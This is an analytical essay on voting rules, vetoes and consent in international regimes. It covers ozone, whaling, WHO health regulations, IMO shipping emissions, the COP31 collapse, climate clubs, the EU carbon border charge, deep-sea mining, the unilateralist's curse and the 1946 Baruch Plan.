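The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its parties can use an "adjustment" to tighten the limits on a chemical the protocol already covers. An adjustment normally binds every party six months after notification, including any that voted against it. The original text required industrialized countries to halve their use of CFCs, the main ozone-destroying gases, by 1998. Adjustments in 1990 and 1992 changed this to an almost complete phase-out by 1996, and the stricter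 limits took effect without ratification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

The parties must try to reach consensus on an adjustment before they vote. If they fail, the adjustment needs two-thirds of the votes cast, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. With 150 developing countries and 46 others voting, any 66 of the 196 could defeat a proposal, but so could any 23 of the 46 countries that are not developing. The double majority therefore mainly protects the industrialized countries, which the developing countries could otherwise outvote.

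In almost four decades the parties have never held such a vote. They have adopted every adjustment by consensus, probably because they need one another's help afterwards. Each government controls the chemicals through its own licences and customs officers, and an outvoted government might enforce the controls badly or leave the treaty. Developing countries comply with help from a fund that industrialized countries pay for, so a majority that angered the donors could lose the money needed to carry out its decision.

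A voting rule may influence negotiations even if it is never used, because a government that holds out knows the others could go ahead without it. It is hard to say how much this mattered for ozone. The United States stood to gain even by acting alone, and chemical companies were developing substitutes, so few large countries had a strong reason to hold out.

The parties found it harder to agree on HFCs, which had replaced CFCs but warm the climate. Some parties proposed controls on HFCs in 2009, but India and several Gulf states resisted formal negotiations for years. A two-thirds majority could have adopted an amendment without them, but the amendment would not have bound them. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 instead gave India, the Gulf states and a few others later deadlines, and everyone accepted the text.

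### Whaling: a majority that used its votes

Members of the International Whaling Commission have been much more willing to vote. Under the commission's 1946 treaty, three-quarters of the members voting can change the catch limits. A member that objects within 90 days is exempt, and its objection gives the others extra time to object. In 1982 the members voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set commercial catches at zero from the 1985–86 season. That was one vote more than they needed. Opponents of whaling had encouraged countries with no whaling industry to join, and each new member had one vote.

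Norway objected to the ban on commercial whaling and still hunts whales commercially. Japan also objected, but it withdrew its objection after the United States threatened its fishing rights in American waters. Japan could not object again because the deadline had passed. It went on hunting under an exception for scientific research, but the International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that its Antarctic programme did not qualify.

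In September 2018 Japan proposed that the International Whaling Commission allow some commercial whaling and make its limits easier to change. Members rejected the proposal by 41 votes to 27. Three months later Japan announced that it would leave the commission, and in July 2019 it resumed commercial whaling. However, it gave up its Antarctic hunt and now kills whales only in its own waters.

The majority got much of what it wanted, since commercial whaling is now a small fraction of what it was. But whaling was worth little to most economies by 1982, and the United States was willing to punish countries that continued it. A majority that banned something as valuable as oil could expect many more objections and departures.

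### Health: silence as acceptance

The World Health Organization (WHO) uses an opt-out rule on a larger scale. Its assembly, in which each member has one vote, can adopt by simple majority regulations against the international spread of disease. These bind every member except those that reject them within a set period. The International Health Regulations, which require governments to report dangerous outbreaks quickly, came to bind 196 countries in this way. An opt-out rule binds even governments that are too busy to act, which would remain outside an ordinary treaty.

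In June 2024 the assembly agreed by consensus to amend the regulations. The amendments created a new highest alert level, the "pandemic emergency", set up a committee to help states carry out the rules, and committed governments to fairer access to vaccines and medicines. States had until 19 July 2025 to reject them, and the United States did so on 18 July. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. complained that the wording was vague and that the changes would give the WHO too much influence over American health policy. The amendments took effect for most other countries that September. The United States had earlier led the successful effort to shorten the rejection period from eighteen months to ten.

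The opt-out rule worked well in one respect, because the country that disagreed could not stop the others. But disease control often depends on the country that does the least to contain an outbreak. The United States left the WHO altogether in January 2026, and if its government reported an outbreak late, the disease could spread to countries that had accepted every rule.

The WHO used an ordinary treaty for its Pandemic Agreement. Slovakia demanded a vote in May 2025, and a committee of the assembly approved the text by 124 to 0, with 11 abstentions. The full assembly adopted it by consensus the next day. But the negotiators had left their hardest question to an annex, which must settle what countries that share samples of dangerous pathogens should receive from the vaccines and drugs that others develop with them. No government can sign the agreement until the assembly adopts this annex,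 which negotiators were due to finish by May 2026. The agreement will then need 60 ratifications to enter into force, and it does not yet bind any state. The opt-out rule, despite American opposition, has so far produced more obligations than the agreement.

### Shipping: from 63 votes to no vote

Shipping produces about 3 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, regulates pollution through annexes to a treaty called MARPOL. Changing an annex takes three steps:

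1. The IMO's environment committee approves a draft. A simple majority is enough.
2. At least six months later, the parties to the annex adopt the draft, by a two-thirds vote if they cannot reach consensus.
3. The change takes effect at least sixteen months after adoption, unless a third of the parties object, or parties whose fleets make up half of the world's tonnage.

A state can also opt out of a change, but this has limited benefit for its shipowners. Countries that accept the change must not treat foreign ships more favourably than their own, so ships from the state that opted out would still have to comply in those countries' ports.

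The committee's draft of April 2025, the Net-Zero Framework, would have put a price on emissions from large ships. It set a stricter and a looser limit on the greenhouse gases a ship could emit per unit of energy, and both tightened over time. In the first years, an owner would pay $100 for each tonne emitted between the two limits and $380 for each tonne above the looser one. The money would go into a fund, partly to help developing countries adopt cleaner shipping.

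The committee approved the draft by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions. If the decision had required consensus, the 16 opposing states could have blocked it. The United States had walked out of the talks, and Pacific island states abstained because they wanted a levy on all emissions.

The parties met in October 2025 to adopt the framework. The week before, the Trump administration threatened the framework's supporters with visa restrictions, port fees, trade investigations and sanctions on officials. Delegates told reporters that American officials had pressured individual negotiators. The United States also argued that the framework should bind only countries that expressly accepted it, which would have removed the advantage of an opt-out rule.

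On 17 October Saudi Arabia called for a vote on adjourning for a year. The motion passed by 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions. Greece and Cyprus, which have large shipping industries, broke with the rest of the European Union and abstained. Adjournment needed only a simple majority. Adopting the framework would have needed 71 of those 106 votes, so it would have failed unless at least 22 of the countries that voted for delay had also voted for it.

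The adjourned session was due to resume on 4 December 2026, if the committee agreed, but the committee's regular meeting ran on through that day. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) explains that this ruled out adoption, because the IMO had circulated the framework for a decision only at the adjourned session. Talks just beforehand had gone badly, and several delegations had argued that this annex could not require ships to make any payments.

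At a press conference, the IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, gave his reason for not forcing a vote. He said that members were looking for a compromise, and that a decision reached at the expense of unity could complicate later work on guidelines, verification and certification (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). Ozone negotiators have avoided votes for much the same reason. A carbon price for ships depends on officials in many countries checking fuel records and issuing certificates.

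Seeking unity has weakened the proposed rule. Most IMO members still support the framework, including the European Union, China, Brazil and the small island states, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). Yet the outline that the committee approved on 4 December would replace the two limits with a single one that later splits in two. It gives no date for the split and no figures for the new limits. It would also let a company that missed its limit invest in cleaner shipping instead of paying into the fund, and perhaps earn a return on the investment. A group of countries that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq had proposed this.

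The new rules would take effect in 2029, two years later than the framework, and negotiations on them resume in April 2027. The rules may not win a majority either. Tonga warned that the outline merely postpones the main disputes. The World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) argues that countries may give up the ambition of their earlier agreement to get consensus. Dominguez's argument would be stronger if the concessions had won over the United States and Saudi Arabia, but so far they have led only to another round of talks.

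### Climate: the missing rule

The UN climate convention required its parties to adopt rules of procedure at their first conference, in 1995. They still have not, because they cannot agree on draft rule 42, which covers voting. One version would let two-thirds of the countries voting settle most questions of substance if attempts at consensus failed. Another would require consensus on nearly all of them. Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters opposed majority voting in 1995, and the parties have since provisionally applied all the draft rules except rule 42. They therefore decide by consensus and would need consensus to adopt a voting rule.

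The parties could also vote to write a voting rule into the treaty, since the convention allows three-quarters of the parties voting to adopt an amendment. Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed this in 2011. But the amendment would take effect only once three-quarters of the parties had ratified it, and the countries most determined to keep their veto could stay out. The proposal was still on the agenda at COP31, the November 2026 climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, where the parties once again left it "held in abeyance" (Goodfellow 2026, *The COP we need*).

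Chairs at these conferences have sometimes declared consensus despite a country's objection. In 2010 the chair in Cancún declared a deal adopted over Bolivia's objection, and in 2012 the chair in Doha overrode Russia. Russia and two allies then blocked much of a negotiating session in 2013 and got an item on decision-making onto the conference agenda. The chair decides whether an objection is serious enough to prevent consensus, and can ignore Bolivia much more easily than Saudi Arabia or the European Union. Without an agreed voting rule, all countries formally have an equal veto, but powerful countries can rely on theirs more.

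### Who blocked the Antalya Pact?

Turkey and Australia, which jointly led COP31, proposed a broad political statement called the Antalya Pact. *COP31 ends with no major deal* (Das, 2026) reports that the final draft reaffirmed the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C and acknowledged that temperatures would soon exceed that limit. It set targets for electrification and carbon capture but did not mention moving away from fossil fuels. On 22 November, two days after the conference should have ended, at least 32 countries, including all 27 members of the European Union, rejected the draft, according to Carbon Brief's *Media reaction* (2026). The conference's president, Murat Kurum of Turkey, declared that there was no agreement. McFarlane and Hobson (2026), in *COP31 climate talks set to collapse as EU and others reject deal*, wrote that the last comparable failure was in Copenhagen in 2009.

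The countries involved disagree about who was responsible. Ireland's climate minister, Darragh O'Brien, speaking for the European Union, said oil states had "hijacked" the conference. In BNN Bloomberg's *OPEC blames EU for COP31 collapse* (2026), the head of OPEC replies that oil producers negotiated in good faith and were not the ones who walked out. The same report says negotiators from several regions believed Saudi officials had unusually close access to the conference's leaders. Kurum denied favouring anyone and said the main obstacles were the European Union's insistence on fossil fuel language and disputes over money.

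Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, also blame the European Union. They write for the Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries, and rely partly on anonymous sources. They say many developing countries were willing to accept the pact despite its weak promises on finance. The African Group could support the text but criticized rich countries for failing to pay what they had promised. An earlier proposal for at least $120 billion a year was no longer in the draft.

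These accounts mostly describe different stages of the same negotiation. *The COP We Need #7* (Goodfellow, 2026) quotes an interview in which Chris Bowen, the Australian climate minister who ran the talks, gave the clearest outline of the dispute. The European Union and others insisted on keeping the words about fossil fuels, and Saudi Arabia said "these words must be out". Saudi Arabia therefore threatened a veto before the final draft appeared, and the European Union vetoed the draft afterwards. OPEC is right about who refused the final text, but that does little to show who made it unacceptable to them.

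Several small countries also refused it. The Marshall Islands said the pact would benefit oil and gas, and Vanuatu objected to accepting warming above 1.5°C without a credible way back. For them the right to refuse consent worked as Besson hopes it will, letting weak states reject a text that stronger ones had shaped. Carbon Brief's *Panama will 'formally object to' COP31 outcome* (2026) describes a letter in which Panama threatened to block any unsatisfactory result. One of Panama's eight demands was that a simple majority should decide when consensus failed.

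### What if they had voted?

Under a two-thirds rule, the conference might have adopted the text that the islands rejected. If all 196 countries that Kurum mentioned had voted and only 32 had opposed the pact, it would have received 164 votes, more than the 131 needed. The conference would then have formally endorsed, over the objections of the Marshall Islands and Vanuatu, a response to climate change that left out its main cause.

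It is much less clear that a vote would have restored the words about fossil fuels. Around 130 countries reportedly backed a letter asking the conference to reflect its 2023 promise to move away from them. If all of these countries had voted for such a text and all others against, it would have fallen one vote short of two-thirds. Even that count is generous. The COP Observatory's *Who gets to explain a failure?* (2026) calls the figure overstated as a measure of opposition to the pact, since signing a letter is easy for a delegation. Chatterjee and Kung list negotiating groups with more than a hundred members that did not support adding a voluntary roadmap for the transition. But some members of these groups had broken ranks, and a country could support the 2023 promise without wanting a roadmap. The stronger text might have won a simple majority, but probably not two-thirds.

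A vote in Antalya would have changed even less outside the conference. The pact was a political statement and would not have bound any country to cut its emissions by a particular amount. In 2023 the parties had already agreed by consensus to move away from fossil fuels, and that agreement still stands, though its absence from a new text matters politically. COP31 did adopt other decisions, including some on finance and adaptation.

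The conference made no progress on its voting rule. Tuvalu, with Monaco's support, proposed a working group to examine the options for voting. The Arab Group opposed this and insisted that consensus was the only way forward. Another group that includes Mexico and Switzerland wanted to adopt the draft rules together with the rule on voting. The parties could not agree on the agenda item on decision-making, so it passed automatically to the next conference under draft rule 16, one of the rules they apply but have not adopted. On 3 December the UN's climate secretariat announced reforms, including more diplomacy between conferences and more advice to host countries. The Straits Times' *UN climate body sets out reforms after collapse of COP31 talks* (2026) reports that the reforms stop short of ending consensus. The secretariat did offer to support any further changes that governments request.

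### Rules, power and interest

Unlike the climate conference in Antalya, the IMO can adopt a rule by a two-thirds vote. Yet countries also failed to agree on a strong text at the IMO talks in London, which ended twelve days after those in Antalya, and Saudi Arabia was a leading opponent at both. The lack of a voting rule therefore cannot fully explain the failure in Antalya.

The voting rule does affect how hard it is to block a decision. At the climate talks, one powerful country could keep two words out of a draft by refusing to accept them. At the IMO, 16 countries lost the vote in April 2025, and the opponents needed a majority by October. The United States had to use diplomacy and open threats to help assemble one, which most countries could not have done. Majority voting thus takes the veto away from most countries but does much less to restrain a state that can reward or punish the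 voters.

Some governments fight so hard because of their economic interests. Oil provided 52 per cent of the Saudi government's income in the first nine months of 2026, according to Muser Press' *Saudi Arabia accused of playing spoiler after COP failure* (2026), and war in the region had damaged tourism and other industries meant to replace it. A country in that position would resist a text on fossil fuels under any procedure. If it lost a vote, it would probably ignore the result, as the theory of self-enforcing votes predicts when the burden of obeying outweighs the benefits of membership. Under the ozone treaty, by contrast, most countries had to give up chemicals for which they could find substitutes.

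Draft rule 42 would still be worth adopting, mainly for its effect on bargaining. A chair who could call a vote would have less reason to write a draft around what the most reluctant country would accept, even if the parties never used the rule, which the ozone treaty suggests is possible. The rule could also help to pass weak texts over the islands' objections, but Panama, Vanuatu and Tuvalu all seem to think that risk is worth taking.

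Supporters of the shipping framework could also enforce it in their ports, where officials can inspect ships, charge them or turn them away. If enough trading countries adopted the framework, a shipowner whose government had refused it would have to comply or give up much of its business. No voting rule can give the climate conference this advantage, because a power station or an oil field stays inside the country that lost the vote.

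## Unilateral measures and clubs of states

A country with busy ports or a large market can put pressure on others without winning a vote or negotiating a treaty. *The Decay of Consent* (Krisch, 2014) examined how far states had turned to such methods. Many lawyers expected global public goods to push states towards institutions that decide by majority. Krisch looked for that change in antitrust, climate change and terrorism financing, which require different numbers of states to act. One large economy can punish a cartel that raises prices everywhere, while cutting emissions depends on the combined effort of all states. Stopping terrorism financing requires every state to act, because a single country with lax banks can shelter the money.

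In antitrust, powerful states mostly act alone. An American court held in 1945 that US antitrust law could apply to agreements made abroad if they were intended to affect the American market and actually affected it. Other governments protested, but the European Union and several large economies later took a similar view, and attempts to agree on global rules failed. In 2001 the European Commission blocked a merger between two American companies, General Electric and Honeywell, that the US authorities had been willing to allow.

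Climate negotiators kept deciding by consensus, but the largest emitters also began to meet in smaller, informal groups. To fight terrorism financing, states rely on Security Council resolutions and on the Financial Action Task Force, an informal body that the G7 countries founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. Its recommendations are soft law, but in 2000 it published a list of 15 uncooperative countries and territories, none of them members, and foreign banks became warier of dealing with them. It later listed others, and by the end of 2006 all those listed had changed their rules enough to be removed.

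Krisch concludes that international law has stayed largely consensual, but that states increasingly bypass it through informal and unilateral action, which depends less on consent and is often strongly hierarchical. Three cases are too few to establish how common this is, but they are evidence against the prediction of a general shift to majority voting.

### Did powerful states ever need consent?

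Benvenisti and Downs, in *Comment on Nico Krisch, "The Decay of Consent"*, doubt that weak states have lost much. They argue that consent was never a major obstacle for the most powerful states. They borrow Joseph Weiler's comparison of a weak state's consent to that of a computer user who clicks "I Agree" on a company's terms because he needs the software. In their view, open domination may even be easier to resist, since powerful governments then have to answer critics and give reasons. They also find no evidence for Krisch's claim that most states have far less influence in the newer arrangements than in treaty-making.

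Their example was the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement then under negotiation. They feared that the United States would press poorer countries into accepting intellectual property rules that put some medicines out of reach. Twelve countries signed the agreement in 2016. When the United States withdrew the next year, the other eleven kept most of the text but suspended many of the intellectual property rules, which suggests that they accepted those rules mainly for access to the American market. Still, Kenya and South Africa refused American demands over the International Criminal Court, so consent was more than a formality for them.

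Ginsburg (2014), in *From Contract to Status*, largely accepts Krisch's account. The title reverses the Victorian scholar Henry Maine's claim that legal systems move from status to contract, so that people's duties come to depend more on what they agree to and less on who they are. Ginsburg sees international law moving partly back toward status.

Ginsburg thinks climate change is an even harder problem than Krisch supposes, because factories can move to countries with weaker rules, which makes a stable climate partly a weakest-link good. This argument holds for steel and cement, but not for a power station that supplies nearby homes, which cannot move abroad. He adds that free trade, the solution to one public goods problem, has made another worse by limiting a state's ability to impose its environmental rules on foreigners.

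### Nordhaus's climate club

Countries that cut their emissions can also use trade to encourage others to do the same, by making outsiders pay more to sell in their markets. In the earlier example of ten states, each state was 3.5 better off not cutting. If treaty members imposed trade costs of 4 on every outsider, each state would be 0.5 better off inside the treaty, and all ten would join.

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) models a club whose members agree on a minimum carbon price, such as $25 per tonne of carbon dioxide, which they may reach through a tax or tradable permits. Members also put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. Most earlier proposals would have charged each product according to the carbon emitted in making it. Nordhaus rejects this because a country harms others through all its emissions, including those from goods it never exports. For example,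 the United States exports less than 1 per cent of its electricity, so a duty based on the carbon emitted in making its exports would hardly affect its coal-fired power stations.

Unlike a threat to stop cutting emissions, a small tariff can benefit the country that imposes it, because a large buyer can push foreign sellers into lowering their prices. Nordhaus uses the example of the United States deciding whether to join a club of the other rich countries, with figures in billions of dollars a year.

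| | Cost of cutting emissions | Benefit from less warming | Effect of tariffs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joins, no tariff | −11.9 | 10.7 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Stays out, no tariff | −0.3 | 7.3 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Joins, 4% tariff | −11.9 | 10.7 | 36.7 | 35.5 |
| Stays out, 4% tariff | −0.3 | 7.3 | −15.6 | −8.6 |

The United States gains $8.2 billion by staying out of the club if there is no tariff, but $44.1 billion by joining if there is one. Much of the gain from joining comes from tariffs on countries still outside, and that part disappears once every country is a member. The cost of leaving then keeps the club together. Nordhaus estimates that a 2 per cent tariff would cost the United States $10 billion a year if it were the only outsider. Leaving would save it $8.2 billion in emissions cuts, so it would stay, but only by a narrow margin.

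He then divided the world into 15 regions and tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff, with tariffs from zero to 10 per cent. No region joined when the tariff was zero.

| Carbon price | Emissions cut if all join | Tariff the club needs |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | 3% achieves all the possible gains |
| $25 | 18% | 3% achieves all the possible gains |
| $50 | 36% | 5% achieves nearly all of them |
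| $100 | 72% | Some regions stay out even at 10% |

A club can achieve less by setting a higher target carbon price. In Nordhaus's model, at medium tariffs, the average carbon price across the world was lower with a target of $100 than with a target of $50, because most regions would rather pay the tariff than join. The club is therefore a promising way to get moderate cuts from nearly everyone, but the model gives little reason to think that tariffs alone could bring emissions close to zero. Nordhaus says that this would take better technology.

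### Retaliation and other objections

The model assumes that outsiders do not retaliate. In the American example, if retaliation wiped out the $36.7 billion gain from tariffs, the United States would still be $7.4 billion better off as a member. If retaliation cost it more than another $7.4 billion, it would be worse off for joining. Retaliation is therefore most dangerous while the club is small and most of the world's trade is outside it.

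The European Union met this problem in 2012, when it began to require emissions permits for all flights to and from its airports. China told its airlines not to comply, and the US Congress passed a law allowing the government to forbid American airlines from complying. The European Union suspended the requirement for intercontinental flights before the end of the year. States do not always retaliate, however. When the United States raised tariffs far above Nordhaus's levels in 2025, China responded with its own, but the European Union prepared tariffs and then settled. A club probably needs the support of most of the largest economies from the start, and Nordhaus admits that he does not know how one would begin.

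Trade law is another obstacle. Nordhaus accepts that a tariff on all of a country's goods would conflict with it, and he proposes amendments that would permit the tariff and forbid retaliation. But the World Trade Organization's rule on equal treatment of members can change only if every member accepts the change, so a club designed to get round the consent requirement would still need the consent of the countries it would penalize. Three-quarters of the members could grant a waiver instead, though in practice they decide by consensus.

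One objection is that the club is unfair to countries that depend heavily on coal. South Africa joined in only 45 per cent of the combinations with a tariff, against 83 per cent for the European Union, and it often lost whether it joined or not. Nordhaus would exempt the poorest countries but rules out payments between members, because some members could always gain by agreeing on a different division. For example, if three regions share a gain of 300 equally, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. This is a reason to fix any payments in advance, but it does not justify making South Africa bear the loss.

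### The European Union's carbon border charge

The closest existing measure to such a penalty is the European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, a carbon duty of the kind Nordhaus thought too weak. It covers steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen, according to Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026). European producers of these goods need permits for their emissions, and the European Union used to give many of them away to protect the producers from foreign competitors. *A guide to the EU CBAM* (Neder, 2026) explains that the charge is meant to replace the free permits and has been fully in force since January 2026.

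Importers will pay in arrears, with certificates for goods imported in 2026 on sale from 1 February 2027 (Silva, 2026, *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*). Accredited verifiers check the emissions that foreign factories report. For now the charge is well below the full carbon price, because the free permits are due to be phased out gradually by 2034.

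Suppose a tonne of imported steel caused 2 tonnes of emissions, European permits cost €80 per tonne of emissions, and the producer has already paid a carbon price of €30 per tonne at home. Ignoring any allowance for free permits, the importer owes 2 × €50, or €100. If the exporting country raised its carbon price to €80, the importer would owe nothing, and that country's government would collect €160 instead of €60. The charge gives foreign governments a reason to tax carbon themselves. In November 2026 the European Commission set detailed rules for these deductions, which explicitly include Turkey's new emissions trading system (Haas 2026, *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*). Turkey sells a lot of steel to Europe, so the charge was probably one of its reasons for creating the system.

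The incentive is much smaller for most countries. A government whose industries export little steel or cement to Europe can ignore the charge, and a company can send its cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere. The charge does more to stop factories from leaving Europe than to make other countries cut their total emissions. On 1 December 2026, European governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to expand and strengthen the charge, which should widen its reach but will not change its basic design.

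Russia began a case against the charge at the World Trade Organization in 2025. China and India object that the European Union is shifting the cost of its climate policy onto poorer countries, which have no vote on the rules. The revenue also stays in Europe, although other countries suffer most of the harm from the emissions. Pressure from a strong country can soften the terms. In an August 2025 trade statement with the United States, the European Union promised to seek more flexibility in how it applies the charge.

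### Mining the deep seabed without the others

The European Union uses access to its market to make outsiders share a burden, but a state can also act unilaterally to take from a commons. The United States, which is not a party to the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea, is moving to license mining of the deep seabed. Parts of the deep Pacific floor are covered in potato-sized nodules that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. Under the Convention, the seabed beyond national jurisdiction and its minerals are the common heritage of mankind, and nobody may mine them without a contract from the International Seabed Authority. The Authority has issued about thirty exploration contracts, but after years of negotiation it still had no rules for commercial mining in April 2025, when President Trump told American agencies to speed up licences under a 1980 US law. Within days, The Metals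 Company, a Canadian firm, applied through its American subsidiary to mine an area between Hawaii and Mexico.

The Authority's secretary-general and China said that mining on this basis would break international law. The United States, which never joined the convention, argues that a treaty does not bind states that have not joined it and that mining is one of the freedoms of the high seas. Its opponents reply that the common heritage principle has become customary international law. The General Assembly declared the principle in 1970 by 108 votes to none, with American support, and some 170 parties have since accepted it in the convention.

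The United States has a better claim to be a persistent objector here than on climate, since it has rejected the convention's mining rules from the beginning. But it objected mainly to the Authority's powers, and it voted for the common heritage principle, which makes it harder to deny that the minerals belong to everyone. It also cannot complain that it was given no voice, because in 1994 the parties rewrote the mining rules largely to meet American objections and reserved a seat for the United States on the Authority's council. The Senate, however, never approved the result.

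An American permit keeps out other American companies, but it does not stop a Chinese company from collecting the same nodules, because the 1980 law disclaims any American sovereignty over the seabed. This illustrates Pavel's argument about fences, since a miner's rights are secure only if other states recognize them. The parties to the convention have promised not to recognize rights acquired outside its rules. The Metals Company relies on a Swiss-based shipping contractor and has arranged to process nodules in Japan, and both Switzerland and Japan are parties. If they kept their promise, they would in effect be acting as a club.

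Iceland's defiance of the old fishing rules helped to create better ones, and defenders of the American policy could cite it as a precedent. But Iceland gained a reason to conserve its fish, while a miner gains nothing by leaving nodules for later, because they grow by only a few millimetres in a million years. A miner with only an American permit also would not owe the Authority the payments that it is supposed to share among states, with particular regard to poor ones.

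### When pressure leaves a real choice

A state that joins a climate club to avoid a tariff has consented under pressure, much as developing countries did when they accepted TRIPS. One way to judge the pressure is to compare the penalty with the harm the state causes by refusing. Nordhaus estimates that the United States, if it stayed outside the club, would emit about 800 million extra tonnes a year and cause $16 billion of damage to other countries. A 2 per cent tariff would cost it $10 billion. A government still has a meaningful choice if the penalty for continuing to pollute is smaller than the harm it does to others. Across all 15 regions, the harm comes to $124 billion and the penalties to $102 billion, although the two do not match closely in every region. A much larger penalty, or one unrelated to the harm, would be harder to distinguish from the threat that led developing countries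 to accept TRIPS.

The European charge does fairly well by this measure, because it rises with the emissions from each product and is reduced by any carbon price already paid. It also leaves governments free to choose their own policies, and a company can lower the charge on its goods even if its government does nothing. The charge does worse on equal treatment if the European Union gives the United States concessions that it would refuse to a weaker country.

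Whether a club is easier to justify than a global majority vote depends on what happens to a state that objects. Suppose that meeting a carbon price would cost a state 30, and the club's penalty for staying out is 10. The state can stay out and lose only 10. If a global majority could impose and enforce the same price, the state would lose 30, though it would have had a vote. A club seems easier to defend when membership is open to all on the same terms and the penalty is no greater than the harm a state causes by staying out.

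A club that excludes weaker states and still penalizes them is harder to defend than a global vote or an open club, because those states have no vote and cannot escape the penalty by joining. The countries on the Financial Action Task Force's first list were close to this position. They could get off the list by adopting the task force's standards, but they had no part in writing them. A global vote would at least have given them a say, and the task force's success does little to justify making a government rewrite its banking laws on the instructions of richer countries.

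The limit on what a dissenting state can lose is a weakness when the danger is catastrophic. A state could pay the penalty and continue dangerous virus research, and the money would not compensate other states for a pandemic.

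## Nuclear weapons and solar geoengineering

A state that runs a dangerous laboratory can avoid new treaty limits by withholding its consent. A virus leaked from that laboratory could spread to other countries whether or not they had accepted the risk. Consent therefore also raises the question of whether those exposed to a risk must agree to it.

Ordinary morality requires consent for some risks, such as those of surgery, but not for others, such as the risk that drivers impose on pedestrians. If anyone exposed to a risk could forbid it, nobody could drive, and hardly any country could build a power station near a border. Driving is acceptable partly because traffic laws keep the danger to each pedestrian small, and partly because most pedestrians also benefit from cars. Both justifications are harder to make for nuclear weapons. Nine states have them, and smoke from cities burning in a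 large nuclear war could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests in countries that took no part. Solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight into space, could likewise let one country change the weather in all the others.

### The unilateralist's curse

These risks would be serious even if every government meant well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can act alone and all of them care only about the common good. Suppose that ten states could each do something that would in fact harm the world. Each studies the matter separately and has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging the act safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 60 per cent, which leaves a 40 per cent chance that at least one acts. For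 N states that each have a probability p of making the mistake, the chance is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each state has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to deploy solar geoengineering, the chance that at least one of twenty states does so is 64 per cent. The risk rises with the number of states able to act, even if no state becomes more careless. Bostrom and his co-authors call this the unilateralist's curse.

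The same arithmetic counts against vetoes. If ten states must all approve a beneficial treaty, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it harmful, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one blocks it. If all 193 UN members must approve, at least one will almost certainly block it.

A majority vote avoids both problems. Six of the ten states would have to make the same mistake, and the chance of that is about 3 in a million if states err independently. If all ten relied on the same flawed climate model, they might all be wrong at once 5 per cent of the time, and voting would not help.

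A vote among only the states able to act is simple to organize, but Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that it may be unfair. Two of three capable states might favour an act that nearly everyone else affected opposes. Such a vote also excludes countries that could have developed the technology but decided it was a bad idea, which biases the result towards states that support it.

A careful government could correct for the curse without a vote. If it knows that several others could act and have not, it should suspect that its own estimate is too optimistic. In one of the article's examples, four agents who cannot communicate should each act only if the benefit they estimate is at least as large as a typical error. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* stresses that people often overlook this correction and assume that the curse afflicts even groups whose members allow for their own fallibility.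 The correction is less reassuring for governments, which may have spent years and billions on a project before asking whether to use it. The curse also covers only honest mistakes, and a state may judge the danger to others correctly but act anyway because it expects to gain.

Deferring to the majority also has a drawback. Bostrom and his co-authors concede that it might have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, the US government's secret history of the Vietnam War. The case for deference is stronger when an irreversible mistake could kill millions of people.

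### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up if the rest of the world accepted international control. The idea came from a report by a group under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company. The group doubted that inspectors alone could stop a country from diverting uranium to bombs, so it proposed that an international authority own the uranium and run every dangerous plant. The authority would spread the plants among several countries so that none would be far behind if the arrangement collapsed.

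President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the twelve-member United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Baruch kept most of the report. His one major change was to insist on addressing punishment, which the report had deliberately avoided so as not to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union.

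His speech, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an authority that would manage or own all atomic activities dangerous to world security and would license and inspect the rest. International ownership would make inspection easier, because if only the authority could lawfully run a plant that made bomb fuel, inspectors would not have to determine the purpose of any other such plant they found. States would agree on penalties for seizing a plant, possessing bomb material or obstructing the authority, and "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". Baruch thought that a country that seized one of the authority's plants could have a bomb within twelve months, which left little time for debate.

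By ratifying the treaty, the Soviet Union would have given delegated consent to punishments that it might later oppose. The United States would have kept making bombs until the system of control was working.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a plan that reversed this order. All states would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out most of the controls. Each state would punish violators under its own law, and the veto would remain. At the UN Security Council's *106th meeting* (1947), Gromyko agreed that violators should be punished, but argued that the Charter already set out how, with the agreement of all five permanent members. He said that abandoning this unanimity meant assuming from the start that the great powers would cheat.

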